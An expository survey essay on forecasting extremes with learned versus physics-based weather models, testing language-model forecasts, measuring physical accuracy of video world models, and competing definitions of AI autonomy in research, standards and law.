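Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on many more events. They count a record whenever the value at a grid cell is more extreme than any ERA5 value for that cell in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017, so a mild January day can set a heat record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, but one heatwave can account for many heat records because neighbouring cells count separately.

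Over all of 2020, three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, had smaller typical errors in wind than HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based system. All but Pangu-Weather also had smaller typical errors in temperature. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than every learned model at nearly all forecast ranges. Its lead was greatest in the first few days, when forecasts are normally most accurate.

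The learned models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. The models predicted temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones, as if each place had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES showed much less of this, and its error for cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to extrapolation, because the equations of motion in HRES hold at any temperature, while a network fitted to past weather has no examples of more extreme conditions.

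The study is limited to deterministic models and two test years, 2018 and 2020. It also mentions a counterexample, the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well, possibly because the storm behaved like past extremes in other regions.

The more serious difficulty is that a deterministic model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 90% chance of reaching 36°C and a 10% chance of reaching 42°C. The average is 36.6°C, so a forecast of the average is 5.4 degrees too low when the record falls. If the rare outcome is 44°C instead, the average is 36.8°C and the shortfall grows to 7.2 degrees. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecaster knows the odds perfectly. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026)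 makes this argument in general form, which weakens the case that growing errors show a failure to extrapolate.

This does not explain why HRES did better on the same days. A single run picked at random from those possibilities would show 36°C nine times out of ten and would be no closer on average. HRES must have had better information about the record days, forecast higher temperatures in general, or benefited from how the forecasts were scored.

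HRES's lead over the learned models on record winds is fairly secure, but the result for record temperatures depends heavily on the reference data used for scoring. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. Two days ahead, all three learned models beat HRES on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, but HRES beat them when scored against the operational analysis. HRES predicted the strength of record winds better with either reference. Zhang and colleagues had also tried a common reference, using a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on operational analyses up to 2021. That version lost to HRES even though its training data included the test year.

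### Probabilistic models on the same problem

A fairer test uses the probability a model gave to the record, which is usually scored with the Brier score. For one forecast, the score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

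Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% gives 0.30, and saying 50% gives 0.25. Exaggeration and excessive caution both worsen the expected score, provided that the average includes days when no record was broken as well as days when one was.

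*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Google DeepMind's ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, on record heat throughout 2022. In forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of the records were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

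A simple statistical correction, fitted on earlier years, closed some of this gap. It cut the physics-based ensemble's complete misses to 9–16%, though the ensemble's Brier score remained clearly worse than the learned models'. The results again depended on the reference dataset, and the learned models lost much of their lead when ERA5 was treated as the truth. ERA5 and the operational analysis agreed on only 317,268 records that year, out of 622,799 in one and 795,818 in the other. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models' Brier scores were 7–19% better for records about three days ahead. This is probably the best evidence in the study, because stations measure the air directly.

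Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on the same year and included records for cold and wind as well. With ERA5 as the reference, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold at the record threshold. On wind, three did better, and a small version of GenCast did much worse. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on a score of both occurrence and severity came from occasions when no record fell. It gave fewer false alarms but was hardly any better when a record did fall. That is useful to anyone who has to act on warnings, but it's weak evidence that the model can predict extremes. For cold, the learned models did give better forecasts of the records that occurred, even those far beyond the old limit.

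The sample of the most extreme events is small. In all of 2022, only 28 cases exceeded the old heat record by two local standard deviations, and several may belong to the same heatwave.

Results for tropical cyclones are similarly mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. The peak winds FGN predicted were still too weak.

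These results do not overturn those of Sun and colleagues, because the newer models had strong cyclones in their training data. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang's group suspects probabilistic models share the limits of deterministic ones and is testing them itself. The evidence from 2022 suggests otherwise for heat and cold, and is inconclusive for wind.

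### Language models and world events

A language model forecasts an event by assigning a probability to the answer to a question, such as "Will the council reopen the near bridge by 1 June?" Developers usually run the model inside a program that searches for news, prompts it for several estimates and averages them. The Brier score measures the accuracy of these forecasts in the same way as for weather forecasts.

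AI forecasts are hard to test. The quick method is a backtest, in which researchers ask a model about past events as if it were still an earlier date. A backtest is sound only if no information from after that date reaches the model, and such information can get in several ways. For example, researchers might ask, as of the start of May, whether a closed bridge will reopen in June. If the training data runs past the reopening, the model may recall it instead of forecasting it. A search restricted to pages from before May may return one that somebody edited in July. Even the choice of question can give the answer away, because if researchers draw their questions from June's newspapers, the bridge probably appears there because something happened to it.

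A little leakage can improve a score substantially. Suppose a forecaster can expect a score of 0.21, as in the 70% example, but the answers to 30% of the questions leak. It scores 0 on those and 0.21 on the rest, for an average of 0.147. The score has improved by 30% without any gain in foresight, and the average doesn't show which answers the forecaster remembered and which it worked out.

Weather researchers face a milder form of this problem. They can test a model on a year that comes after its training data, and the model's only input is the starting state of the atmosphere, so it cannot look up what happened. A language model with web access is harder to isolate from reports of the events it is asked to forecast.

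The reliable remedy is to ask about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares language models with human forecasters, uses such questions, and so do the tournaments for AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. However, the forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known, and developers may have replaced the models that took part by the time the last questions have answers.

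Rankings from such contests can mislead even without leakage. The entrant is usually a model together with its scaffold, so a win may reflect good searching as much as a good model. When there are many entrants, the winner was probably lucky as well as good. A single surprise, such as a snap election, can also settle dozens of questions at once, just as one heatwave can break thousands of local records, so a contest with 300 questions may contain far fewer independent tests.

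### Familiar and unprecedented change

In either field, an average score is a poor guide to how well a forecaster predicts rare events. Suppose a contest has 100 questions, 99 of them routine and one about an unprecedented shock that then happens, and lower scores are better. Forecaster A averages 0.10 on the routine questions and gave the shock a 1% chance, which scores 0.98. Forecaster B averages 0.11 on the routine questions but gave the shock a 60% chance, which scores 0.16. A wins overall, with 0.109 against 0.111, although only B gave a useful warning. Similarly, the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones had average scores as good as the full model's but failed on the storms that do the most damage.

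Whether an event is unprecedented also depends on the place. London broke its heat record in July 2022, but a global model's training data already included such temperatures from many hotter cities. Most events in the studies of record-breaking weather were likewise new locally but had occurred elsewhere, and the best learned models now handle many of them well. Only Sun and colleagues removed a whole class of event from the training data everywhere in the tropics, and in that experiment the model failed. On present evidence, learned weather models can apply a pattern from one region to another, but they have not been shown to extend it to events stronger than any in their training data.

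AI systems can probably also transfer some of what they learn about political and economic events from one country to another, since a bank run that is new in one place may resemble earlier ones abroad. But the physics of a cyclone is the same in the Pacific as in the Atlantic, whereas banking laws differ between countries and governments rewrite them. People, unlike storms, also react to forecasts. And forecasters have no independent model of politics, comparable to the equations of motion, to use when events differ from those the learned model was trained on.

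Sun and colleagues' test would be hard to repeat with language models, because someone would have to pretrain a model on text without any account of, say, a pandemic, and then ask it about the early weeks of one. Until that is done, a good forecast of a shock could reflect either general understanding or memory of a similar case.

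## Predicting physical events from video

Physical events are a fairer test of prediction than elections or wars, because physicists know the laws that govern a falling ball, anyone can drop the ball again, and a newly filmed drop cannot be in a model's training data. Video models predict what happens next from a few frames or a single picture. A robot could use such predictions to compare possible movements before making one.

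### Future frames and abstract representations

Cosmos, a family of models from the chip company NVIDIA, generates future video frames. NVIDIA trained it on more than 100 million clips, according to *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A frame generator first compresses the video into a smaller array of numbers, because one second of raw video contains tens of millions of pixel values. It then produces the array for the coming frames in one of two ways. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the opening frames, until a coherent clip remains. An autoregressive model predicts the continuation one piece at a time, using its own earlier output, as FourCastNet does. A decoder then turns the array back into pixels.

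Google's Veo makes video clips from a text prompt and an optional starting image. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 continues a scene in response to a user's movements, so it is an action-conditioned model.

One practical argument for generating frames is that large video collections are easier to obtain than recordings with reliable labels for actions and rewards (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*). Supporters also argue that predicting the next frame forces a model to learn physics, since it can't place a falling ball correctly without accounting for gravity.

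V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, is a latent-space model that predicts summaries instead of frames. One neural network, the encoder, converts video into these summaries, called representations. During training, the developers hide part of a clip, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the hidden part's representation from the visible part. Training reduces the gap between this estimate and the representation that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the full clip. This copy helps prevent Zhu's extreme case of a summary that never changes.

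Planning requires a second stage, in which the developers train a predictor on recordings of a robot arm. This predictor estimates the next representation from the current one and a proposed movement. A person then supplies a picture of the desired result, such as a cup on a plate. The system runs many sequences of movements through the predictor and selects the one whose predicted result is closest to the picture's representation. The arm makes the first movement in that sequence, then the system takes a new camera image and plans again.

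The argument for this design is that most of the detail in a video is irrelevant to any decision. A frame generator has to predict how every leaf behind a ball will flutter, whereas a representation can omit the leaves. The drawback is that nobody can check the predictions for mistakes by watching them, and whatever the encoder omits is missing from every plan, even when it matters.

### Natural-looking clips with the wrong gravity

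Suppose a model simulates gravity at 7 m/s² instead of 9.8. A ball released from rest falls ½gt², so after half a second the real ball has fallen 1.225 m and the simulated one 0.875 m, which leaves it 0.35 m too high. A gripper that closed at the predicted position would miss. Yet the clip looks natural, because it matches a film of a real fall played at 85% speed (√(7/9.8) ≈ 0.85). A viewer who doesn't know the playback speed or the size of the scene can't detect the error.

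Upadhyay and colleagues therefore measured gravity directly in generated videos. They filmed falling objects in front of a checkerboard of known size, gave each model the start of the film, tracked the object through the generated continuation and fitted a curve to its positions. On the real films, this method gave 9.78 ± 0.38 m/s². For straight drops, the smaller version of Cosmos 2 gave 8.93 ± 4.79 m/s², and the newer Cosmos 2.5 gave 4.78 ± 4.47 m/s². The wide ranges matter more than the averages because a robot would act on individual clips. Across the range for Cosmos 2, a dropped object falls between 0.52 m and 1.71 m in half a second.

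Models that start from a single picture did worse. In computer-rendered scenes of straight drops, objects accelerated at 5.8 m/s² in Kling 3.0's videos, about 1.2 m/s² in those from Wan 2.2 and Runway Gen-4.5, and 0.57 m/s² in those from LTX-2.0. An acceleration of 1.2 m/s² matches an ordinary fall played at about a third of normal speed, so these models may partly be producing slow motion. Slow motion would explain a low average, but not the large differences between clips of similar drops.

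A judge who only looks at the clips can miss physical errors. *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on WorldModelBench, which uses a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) as the judge. Veo 3 received 4.80 out of 5 for physics. LTX-2 received full marks for gravity, although the gravity measured in its clips was about a seventeenth of the real value.

More recent models still have trouble with falling objects. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 and Cosmos 3 Super, on 40 tasks. Its measurements don't require a checkerboard because they test relations that hold at any scale or speed. In free fall, for example, distance should grow with the square of time, so a clip with a constant gravity of 7 m/s² would pass even though the real value is about 9.8. Every free-fall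 clip passed a preliminary check that the objects stayed visible and continuous, but the average combined score was only 26.6 out of 100. Since passing the check is worth at least 12 points, the average score for physics alone can be no more than about 17 out of 100.

Seedance 2.5 had the highest overall score, 57.8. All eight models scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels, and Gao and colleagues suggest that tasks involving a stable arrangement may be easier than those involving precise motion. Animations drawn to obey the laws scored 97.5 with the measuring tools, so faulty tools probably don't explain the low scores. However, generated video is harder to measure than clean animation.

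### Comparison with real experiments

Physics-IQ tests models' predictions against recordings of real events. Motamed and colleagues introduced it in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), which appeared at the computer vision conference WACV 2026. They filmed 66 experiments, such as falling dominoes and liquids in motion, from three angles. A model is given up to three seconds of each film and predicts the next five. The score measures how closely the prediction matches the recording in its pixels and in where, when and how strongly things move. The researchers filmed every experiment twice to measure how much the outcome varies naturally, and this variation sets the maximum score.

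The first models tested, including Sora and Lumiere, did badly, and the visual realism of their clips was largely unrelated to physical accuracy. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues later audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026). Of the 198 films used for scoring, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained irrelevant movement that affected the score. After correcting these problems and revising the scoring formula, they tested six newer models. Grok Imagine Video scored highest, with 34.8 out of 100, followed by HunyuanVideo 1.5 (33.4), Wan 2.2 (32.2), Cosmos3-Nano (29.1), Sora 2 (26.5) and P-Video (25.3).

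These scores depend on more than how well a model predicts physics. Under the original scoring, clearer prompts alone raised Sora 2's score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because they reduced unwanted camera movement. A single run of Sora 2 in October 2025 had scored 42.8 with the old prompts. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed that the product did much worse in April 2026, so a result for a commercial model may not hold a few months later, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

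A single recording also shows only one outcome, even when several were possible. If a block could have fallen left or right and the recording shows it falling left, a model that predicted right loses points for a valid prediction.

### Events with several possible outcomes

Repeated video predictions can serve as an ensemble, just as repeated weather forecasts do. Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *PAWBench*, gave each of eleven models the same picture and instruction 50 times and counted the outcomes. In 25 of their 50 scenes, such as a coin toss, symmetry or calculation gives the correct probabilities. They measured the error as the total variation distance:

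TVD = ½ Σ |p̂(y) − q(y)|

Here p̂(y) is the share of clips that end in outcome y, and q(y) is the correct probability of y. If a fair coin lands heads in 70% of a model's clips, the error is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, which the benchmark reports as 20.

Cosmos 3 Super had the smallest average error, 20.5, and the mean across all eleven models was 31.2. These errors are too large to be due to chance. When the researchers drew equally large samples from the correct probabilities, the average error stayed below 9.22 in 99% of simulations. A vision-language model labeled the outcomes and agreed with a human panel on 81% of the clips where both gave a clear answer. Mislabeled clips add some noise, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap between the models' errors and those expected by chance.

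In the other 25 scenes, such as a bowling ball rolling into pins, people can list the possible outcomes but can't reliably calculate their probabilities. The measure for these scenes is the share of possible outcomes that appear at least once in a model's clips. It ranged from 42% for Veo 3.1 Fast to 72% for LTX-2.3, though LTX-2.3's figure excludes seven scenes where too few clips had a readable outcome. A missing outcome can be dangerous for a robot. If a pedestrian steps left in all 50 predictions, the robot has no reason to prepare for a step to the right.

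Pu and colleagues also changed the scenes. When they tilted a pencil, which changes the way it will probably fall, the models' predictions shifted too little or in the wrong direction. When they added text to a Galton board, in which balls drop through rows of pegs, the predicted outcomes shifted even though the text has no effect on the balls.

Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. The researchers trained five versions of Wan 2.2 on different mixtures of pencils falling left and right. An upright pencil should fall each way half the time, and one that leans left should always fall left. With 20% left-falling examples, the upright pencil came closest to an even split, but the leaning one fell left only half the time. With 80%, the leaning pencil always fell left, but the upright one also did in nearly every clip. The models learned how often pencils fell left in their training data but did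 not learn well enough how tilt changes the odds.

### Whether the predictions help a robot choose actions

Meta's researchers used V-JEPA 2's planning procedure to make robot arms pick up and place objects in laboratories that were absent from the training data. This is good evidence that a robot can do short tasks of this type without generating any video frames. It is weaker evidence that the system can predict far ahead, because the robot takes a new image after each movement and can correct an error before it grows. A person also has to supply an image of the goal.

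*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 frame generators and tried six of them on two tasks in a robot simulator. As planners, the models generated a video of the task from an instruction, and a second network worked out the robot's movements from the video. The models also generated 25 artificial examples of each task, which the researchers used to train π0.5, an existing robot policy. The table gives success rates over 100 attempts.

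| Model | As planner: adjust bottle | As planner: click bell | π0.5 trained on its videos: adjust bottle | π0.5 trained on its videos: click bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 20% | 21% | 45% | 71% |
| Wan 2.2 | 12% | 20% | 15% | 41% |
| Genie Envisioner | 10% | 20% | 7% | 21% |
| RoboMaster | 8% | 20% | 7% | 68% |
| Vidar | 2% | 19% | 13% | 53% |
| TesserAct | 1% | 35% | 1% | 35% |

After training on real data, π0.5 succeeded 77% of the time with the bottle and 66% with the bell, far more often than any of the planners. Without task training, it succeeded 2% and 5% of the time, so the artificial examples usually helped. Shang and colleagues note that two models beat real data on the bell, but with 100 attempts, leads of 2 and 5 percentage points could be due to chance. TesserAct's figures are the same in both tests, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

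These planners generated one likely video and followed it, rather than comparing alternatives as V-JEPA 2 does. The results therefore don't show how well a frame generator would perform if the robot used it to choose among several actions.

A third use is to test robot policies inside a model instead of in the real world. Shang and colleagues tested five versions of the policy π0.5 this way. CtrlWorld, a model that takes the robot's movements as input, gave success rates that correlated strongly with those from a simulator. Cosmos-Predict 2.5's correlated more weakly. Both models overestimated success, so CtrlWorld may be useful for ranking policies but not for deciding whether one is reliable enough.

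The paper's main claim is that good video does not guarantee good planning. Its combined video score correlated strongly with human ratings (0.825) but less with planning success (0.360). The second figure is very uncertain. If it rests on the six models in the planning test, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.91, which is compatible with no relation or a strong one. The low success rates are firmer evidence that current video quality is not enough for planning.

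Errors in predicting contact may be part of the reason. *WorldPhy* (2026) tested 13 models on 300 robot scenes and found persistent weaknesses in predicting how objects respond to contact and support one another, both of which matter for a robot that handles objects. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) extends the earlier benchmark to touch, real robots and policies that learn by trial and error inside the model.

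### Judging a model by the decisions it supports

Yu and colleagues argue that a model offered as a tool for choosing actions should be judged by the actions it leads to. They favour testing whether the model predicts the results of actions a robot could have taken, ranks policies correctly and helps to improve them. They accept video quality as a proper target for models meant only to make videos. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) likewise argues that evaluation should reflect the quality of the resulting decisions.

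The proposal draws on an old finding in reinforcement learning that a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a robot can act with it. One reason is that a planner searches for actions with good predicted results, so it tends to find the model's mistakes. For example, a model might recognize 98% of failing actions but predict success for the other 2%. If its errors are independent, a planner that considers 100 failing actions has an 87% chance of finding at least one that the model predicts will succeed, and it may well choose that action.

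The accuracy a model needs also depends on the decision it is used for. A delivery robot that only has to stop when something falls in front of it will stop whether its model puts gravity at 7 or 9.8 m/s², but a robot that has to catch the object needs the right value. A general physics score would penalize the first robot's model for an error that doesn't affect whether the robot stops.

But decision tests can miss errors, as the same example shows. A company that had tested its model only on stopping would find the error when it asked the robot to catch something, whereas a measurement of gravity would reveal it beforehand. Failures in decision tests are also hard to interpret because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, the scores often describe a whole chain of components. In WorldArena, for instance, a planner may have failed because the second network misread a good video. Testing the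 results of alternative actions properly can also be slow, because it can require returning a real robot to the same starting position many times.

The proposal is therefore right about whether a model is fit for a stated use, but physical measurements are still needed to find the cause of a failure and to judge untried uses. Decision tests can also compare both designs on the same task. V-JEPA 2 generates no frames, so benchmarks that score them cannot test it. Genie 3 does generate frames, but none of the five main benchmarks includes it (the Genie Envisioner in WorldArena is a different system), so its physical accuracy is untested there.

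## What autonomy and "without supervision" mean

Researchers, engineers and lawmakers use "autonomy" and "without supervision" in different ways, so they can reach opposite verdicts on the same machine. V-JEPA 2, for example, learned its representations from unlabelled video, but a person has to supply a picture of the finished task before it can plan a robot arm's movement. Whether it works "without supervision" depends on whether the phrase means without labels or without human direction.

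### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

In machine learning, "unsupervised" usually describes training on data without labels, which are descriptions added by people, such as "kerb" or "pedestrian". A language model that learns to predict the next word of ordinary text needs no labels, because the right answer is already in the text.

"Unsupervised" can also describe self-taught behaviour, which people have not shaped by demonstrating what to do or by rewarding the system for doing it. In ordinary speech, the word usually describes how a system is used rather than how it was trained. It means unattended operation, in which nobody is watching the system or approving its actions.

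A system can have any one of these without the others. A language model trained only on web pages might draft letters that a clerk reads before posting. It learned without labels, but it imitates what people have written and never operates unattended. A spam filter may have learned entirely from messages that users marked as junk, so those marks determine what it does, but it sorts thousands of messages a day without anyone checking.

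It is less common for a system to teach itself how to behave but still operate under human supervision. For example, a delivery robot with an object detector trained on labelled photographs might then learn to steer by trial and error. It gets a reward for visiting places where its world model predicts badly, so it explores without anyone showing it a route or scoring its driving. A technician with a stop button walks beside it throughout.

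Even in this case an engineer wrote the rule that rewards exploration, so self-taught behaviour is a matter of degree. In *INSYTE*, a framework for classifying AI systems, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues rank systems by how little their engineers specified. At Level 0, engineers wrote every rule. At Level 3, the system learned mostly from labelled data, or by trial and error with frequent human feedback. At Level 5, it received little more than high-level objectives. They describe this as freedom from the engineer, as distinct from freedom from the operator. But the scale puts labels and feedback in a single ranking, so it has no clear place for the exploring robot, whose detector belongs at Level 3 and whose steering is nearer Level 5.

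### Independence from the designer's knowledge

In a widely used textbook definition, from Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents*, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on "the prior knowledge of its designer rather than on its own percepts". Percepts are the input from the agent's sensors. An autonomous agent should therefore learn what it can to make up for prior knowledge that is incomplete or wrong. This definition does not depend on whether the agent's data is labelled or whether anyone is watching it.

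Their examples of agents without autonomy are insects. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if someone removes the ball on the way, the beetle still makes the motions of plugging the nest. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, checks inside the burrow, and comes back out for the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, even after dozens of repetitions. Nobody supervises either insect, but neither can learn that an assumption built in by evolution has failed. The delivery robot that drives to the closed bridge every day has the same problem.

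Russell and Norvig recommend giving an agent some initial knowledge and an ability to learn, rather than complete autonomy from the start, because an agent with no built-in knowledge and no experience could only act at random. As the agent learns, its behaviour can become effectively independent of what its designer knew.

Pretraining makes this definition hard to apply. A language model's weights store patterns from text that the model processed but its developers chose. Almost every pretrained model is highly autonomous if that text counts as the model's percepts, but hardly any is if it counts as the designer's prior knowledge. One solution is to apply the definition only after release. The dung beetle's problem is that it doesn't respond to losing its ball, wherever its habits came from. A tester can similarly change something after deployment, such as closing a bridge, and observe whether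 the system adjusts. By that test, a frozen model with a log has some autonomy until someone erases the log.

Russell and Norvig join autonomy with learning, but Lassiter and Bent's survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), treats learning and adaptation as a separate dimension. It defines autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. It also finds that companies disagree about what an agent is. OpenAI's definition stresses doing tasks independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses a language model's control over its own process and use of tools.

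### Independence from the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, which can be a person or another AI agent. Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user:

| Level | User's role | How a delivery robot might work |
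|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the route and drives, and the robot suggests a turn on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the robot share the planning and driving, and the user can take the controls at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The robot plans and drives, but asks for advice, such as whether to prefer quiet streets |
| 4 | Approver | The robot contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential step |
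| 5 | Observer | The user can read the robot's log and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot of autonomy on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which tools can extend. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same two axes to regulated industries and notes that low autonomy is often deliberate, since legal requirements can reserve certain decisions for people.

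However, the test that Feng and colleagues propose in the Knight First Amendment Institute's edition of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* does depend on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, the agent is at Level 5. Otherwise a person gives approvals, then advice, and then becomes more closely involved, until the agent reaches the threshold. The amount of help it needs determines its level.

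Suppose two delivery robots have identical controls, and neither ever contacts its user. One completes 95% of its deliveries and the other 60%. With a threshold of 90%, only the first robot reaches Level 5, although the developers made the same design choice for both. The test can be defended because it finds the level at which an agent can do its job, which a regulator would want to know before certifying it. But "autonomy" then covers both how much freedom the developers gave the agent and how much freedom it can use successfully.

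*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes inspecting the code around an agent instead. This is cheaper than running the agent and avoids the risks, but Feng and colleagues object that it doesn't capture how people and the agent interact. For example, code can show that an agent must request approval, but not whether anyone reads the request. They call careless approval "rubber stamping", and argue that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval.

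### Scales for vehicles and other machines

The best-known scale is for cars. SAE International, an engineering body, and the International Organization for Standardization published the current definitions in 2021. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. At Level 1, the system controls either the steering or the speed. At Level 2, it controls both, but a person must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 system drives by itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no one ready to take over while it stays within set conditions, such as a mapped district in dry weather. Level 5 removes those conditions.

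Porter and colleagues criticize such scales for combining different characteristics into one number. Level 3 also means different things in different industries. A Level 3 car has a human as its fallback, while a Level 3 ship on one maritime scale does not. A low level can make a system seem low-risk when it isn't, and marketing can make a system seem more autonomous than it is, as with the name "Autopilot" for a Level 2 system.

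These are good reasons not to use the driving levels as a general measure of autonomy. They matter less for the levels' original purpose, which is to establish whether the person or the machine has to drive at a given moment. A single number works well for that, but it doesn't show how difficult the driving is. A shuttle that circles a car park and a taxi that covers a whole city may both be at Level 4.

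The ALFUS framework, produced for the American standards agency NIST in 2005, rates a system separately on the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment and its independence from a human operator. A count of human interventions means little without the first two ratings, even though they could be seen as measuring capability rather than autonomy. For example, a robot that needs no help in an empty car park hasn't shown more independence than one that needs help once a day in a street market.

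INSYTE has eight dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Porter and colleagues define autonomy as "the capacity to accomplish objectives independently of human operational control", and two of the dimensions measure it directly. Independence from intervention runs from systems that need continuous human action to those that need none. Independence from oversight runs from systems that people monitor constantly to those whose records people examine only after an accident. The two can differ, because a system that rarely needs help may still have to be observed for legal reasons. The remaining dimensions are underspecification (how little engineers specified), adaptiveness, the breadth and depth of what the system does, and its environment's diversity and pace of change.

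With six levels on eight dimensions, there are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible profiles. The framework therefore describes systems without ranking them, and anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer must still decide which dimensions matter. Porter and colleagues accept this because they want to show differences that a single level would not show. The wording is a more practical weakness, because two assessors could easily disagree about which level applies. For intervention, "minimal" help during long operation is Level 3 and "occasional" help is Level 4.

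Sixteen people tried the framework on systems such as robotaxis and medical robots. After revisions, all nine people in the second round found the process usable or usable with "some effort". The trial is modest evidence that people can apply the levels, but it doesn't show that different people would assign the same level to the same system.

### The legal definitions

Porter and colleagues quote a definition of an AI system that the member states of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, approved in May 2024. It describes a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input what to produce, such as a forecast, text, a recommendation or a decision. The system's output can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The definition adds that AI systems vary in their "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

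Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act is nearly the same but makes these features part of the main definition. An AI system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system with frozen weights still qualifies.

"Varying levels" sets no minimum, so the autonomy condition arguably excludes nothing, since every machine meets it to some degree. In practice, systems fall outside the definition mainly because they don't "infer" how to generate their output. A plain thermostat, for example, applies a rule that an engineer wrote, so it doesn't infer in any ordinary sense. The definition doesn't need a precise scale of autonomy because it only determines which systems the Act covers, and the duties that follow depend largely on what a system is for.

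Article 3(1) leaves a larger gap on adaptiveness because it doesn't specify whether the weights have to change. A delivery robot with fixed weights still adapts its behaviour after deployment if it records closed bridges in a log. A company could plausibly describe the robot as adaptive in an advertisement and as fixed in a safety document.

### Autonomy as information

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed a measure that doesn't mention people at all. As Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes it:

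Aₘ = H(Vₜ | Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ) − H(Vₜ | Vₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ)

V is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and m is the number of past environment states included. The vertical line means "given". H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome.

The formula compares two uncertainties about the system's next state. The first term is the uncertainty of an observer who knows the recent history of the environment. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the observer also knows the system's previous state. The difference is the information about the next state that the previous state adds to what the environment's history provides.

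Many thermostats have a gap between the temperatures at which they turn the boiler on and off. Suppose one turns it on at 19°C and off at 21°C, and leaves it as it was in between. If the room warms and cools at the same speed, an observer who sees a single reading of 20°C can't tell whether the boiler is on, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the boiler's previous state removes that uncertainty, so the score at that moment is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Unpredictability alone doesn't count as autonomy, though. A boiler that followed a fresh coin toss every minute would score 1 − 1 = 0, because knowing its previous state would not help the observer.

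With two past readings (m = 2), the thermostat's score falls almost to zero. Readings of 19.9°C and then 20°C show that the room is warming, so the boiler is almost certainly on, and knowing its previous state adds hardly any information. But the room is warming because of the boiler, so the formula attributes to the environment something the system caused.

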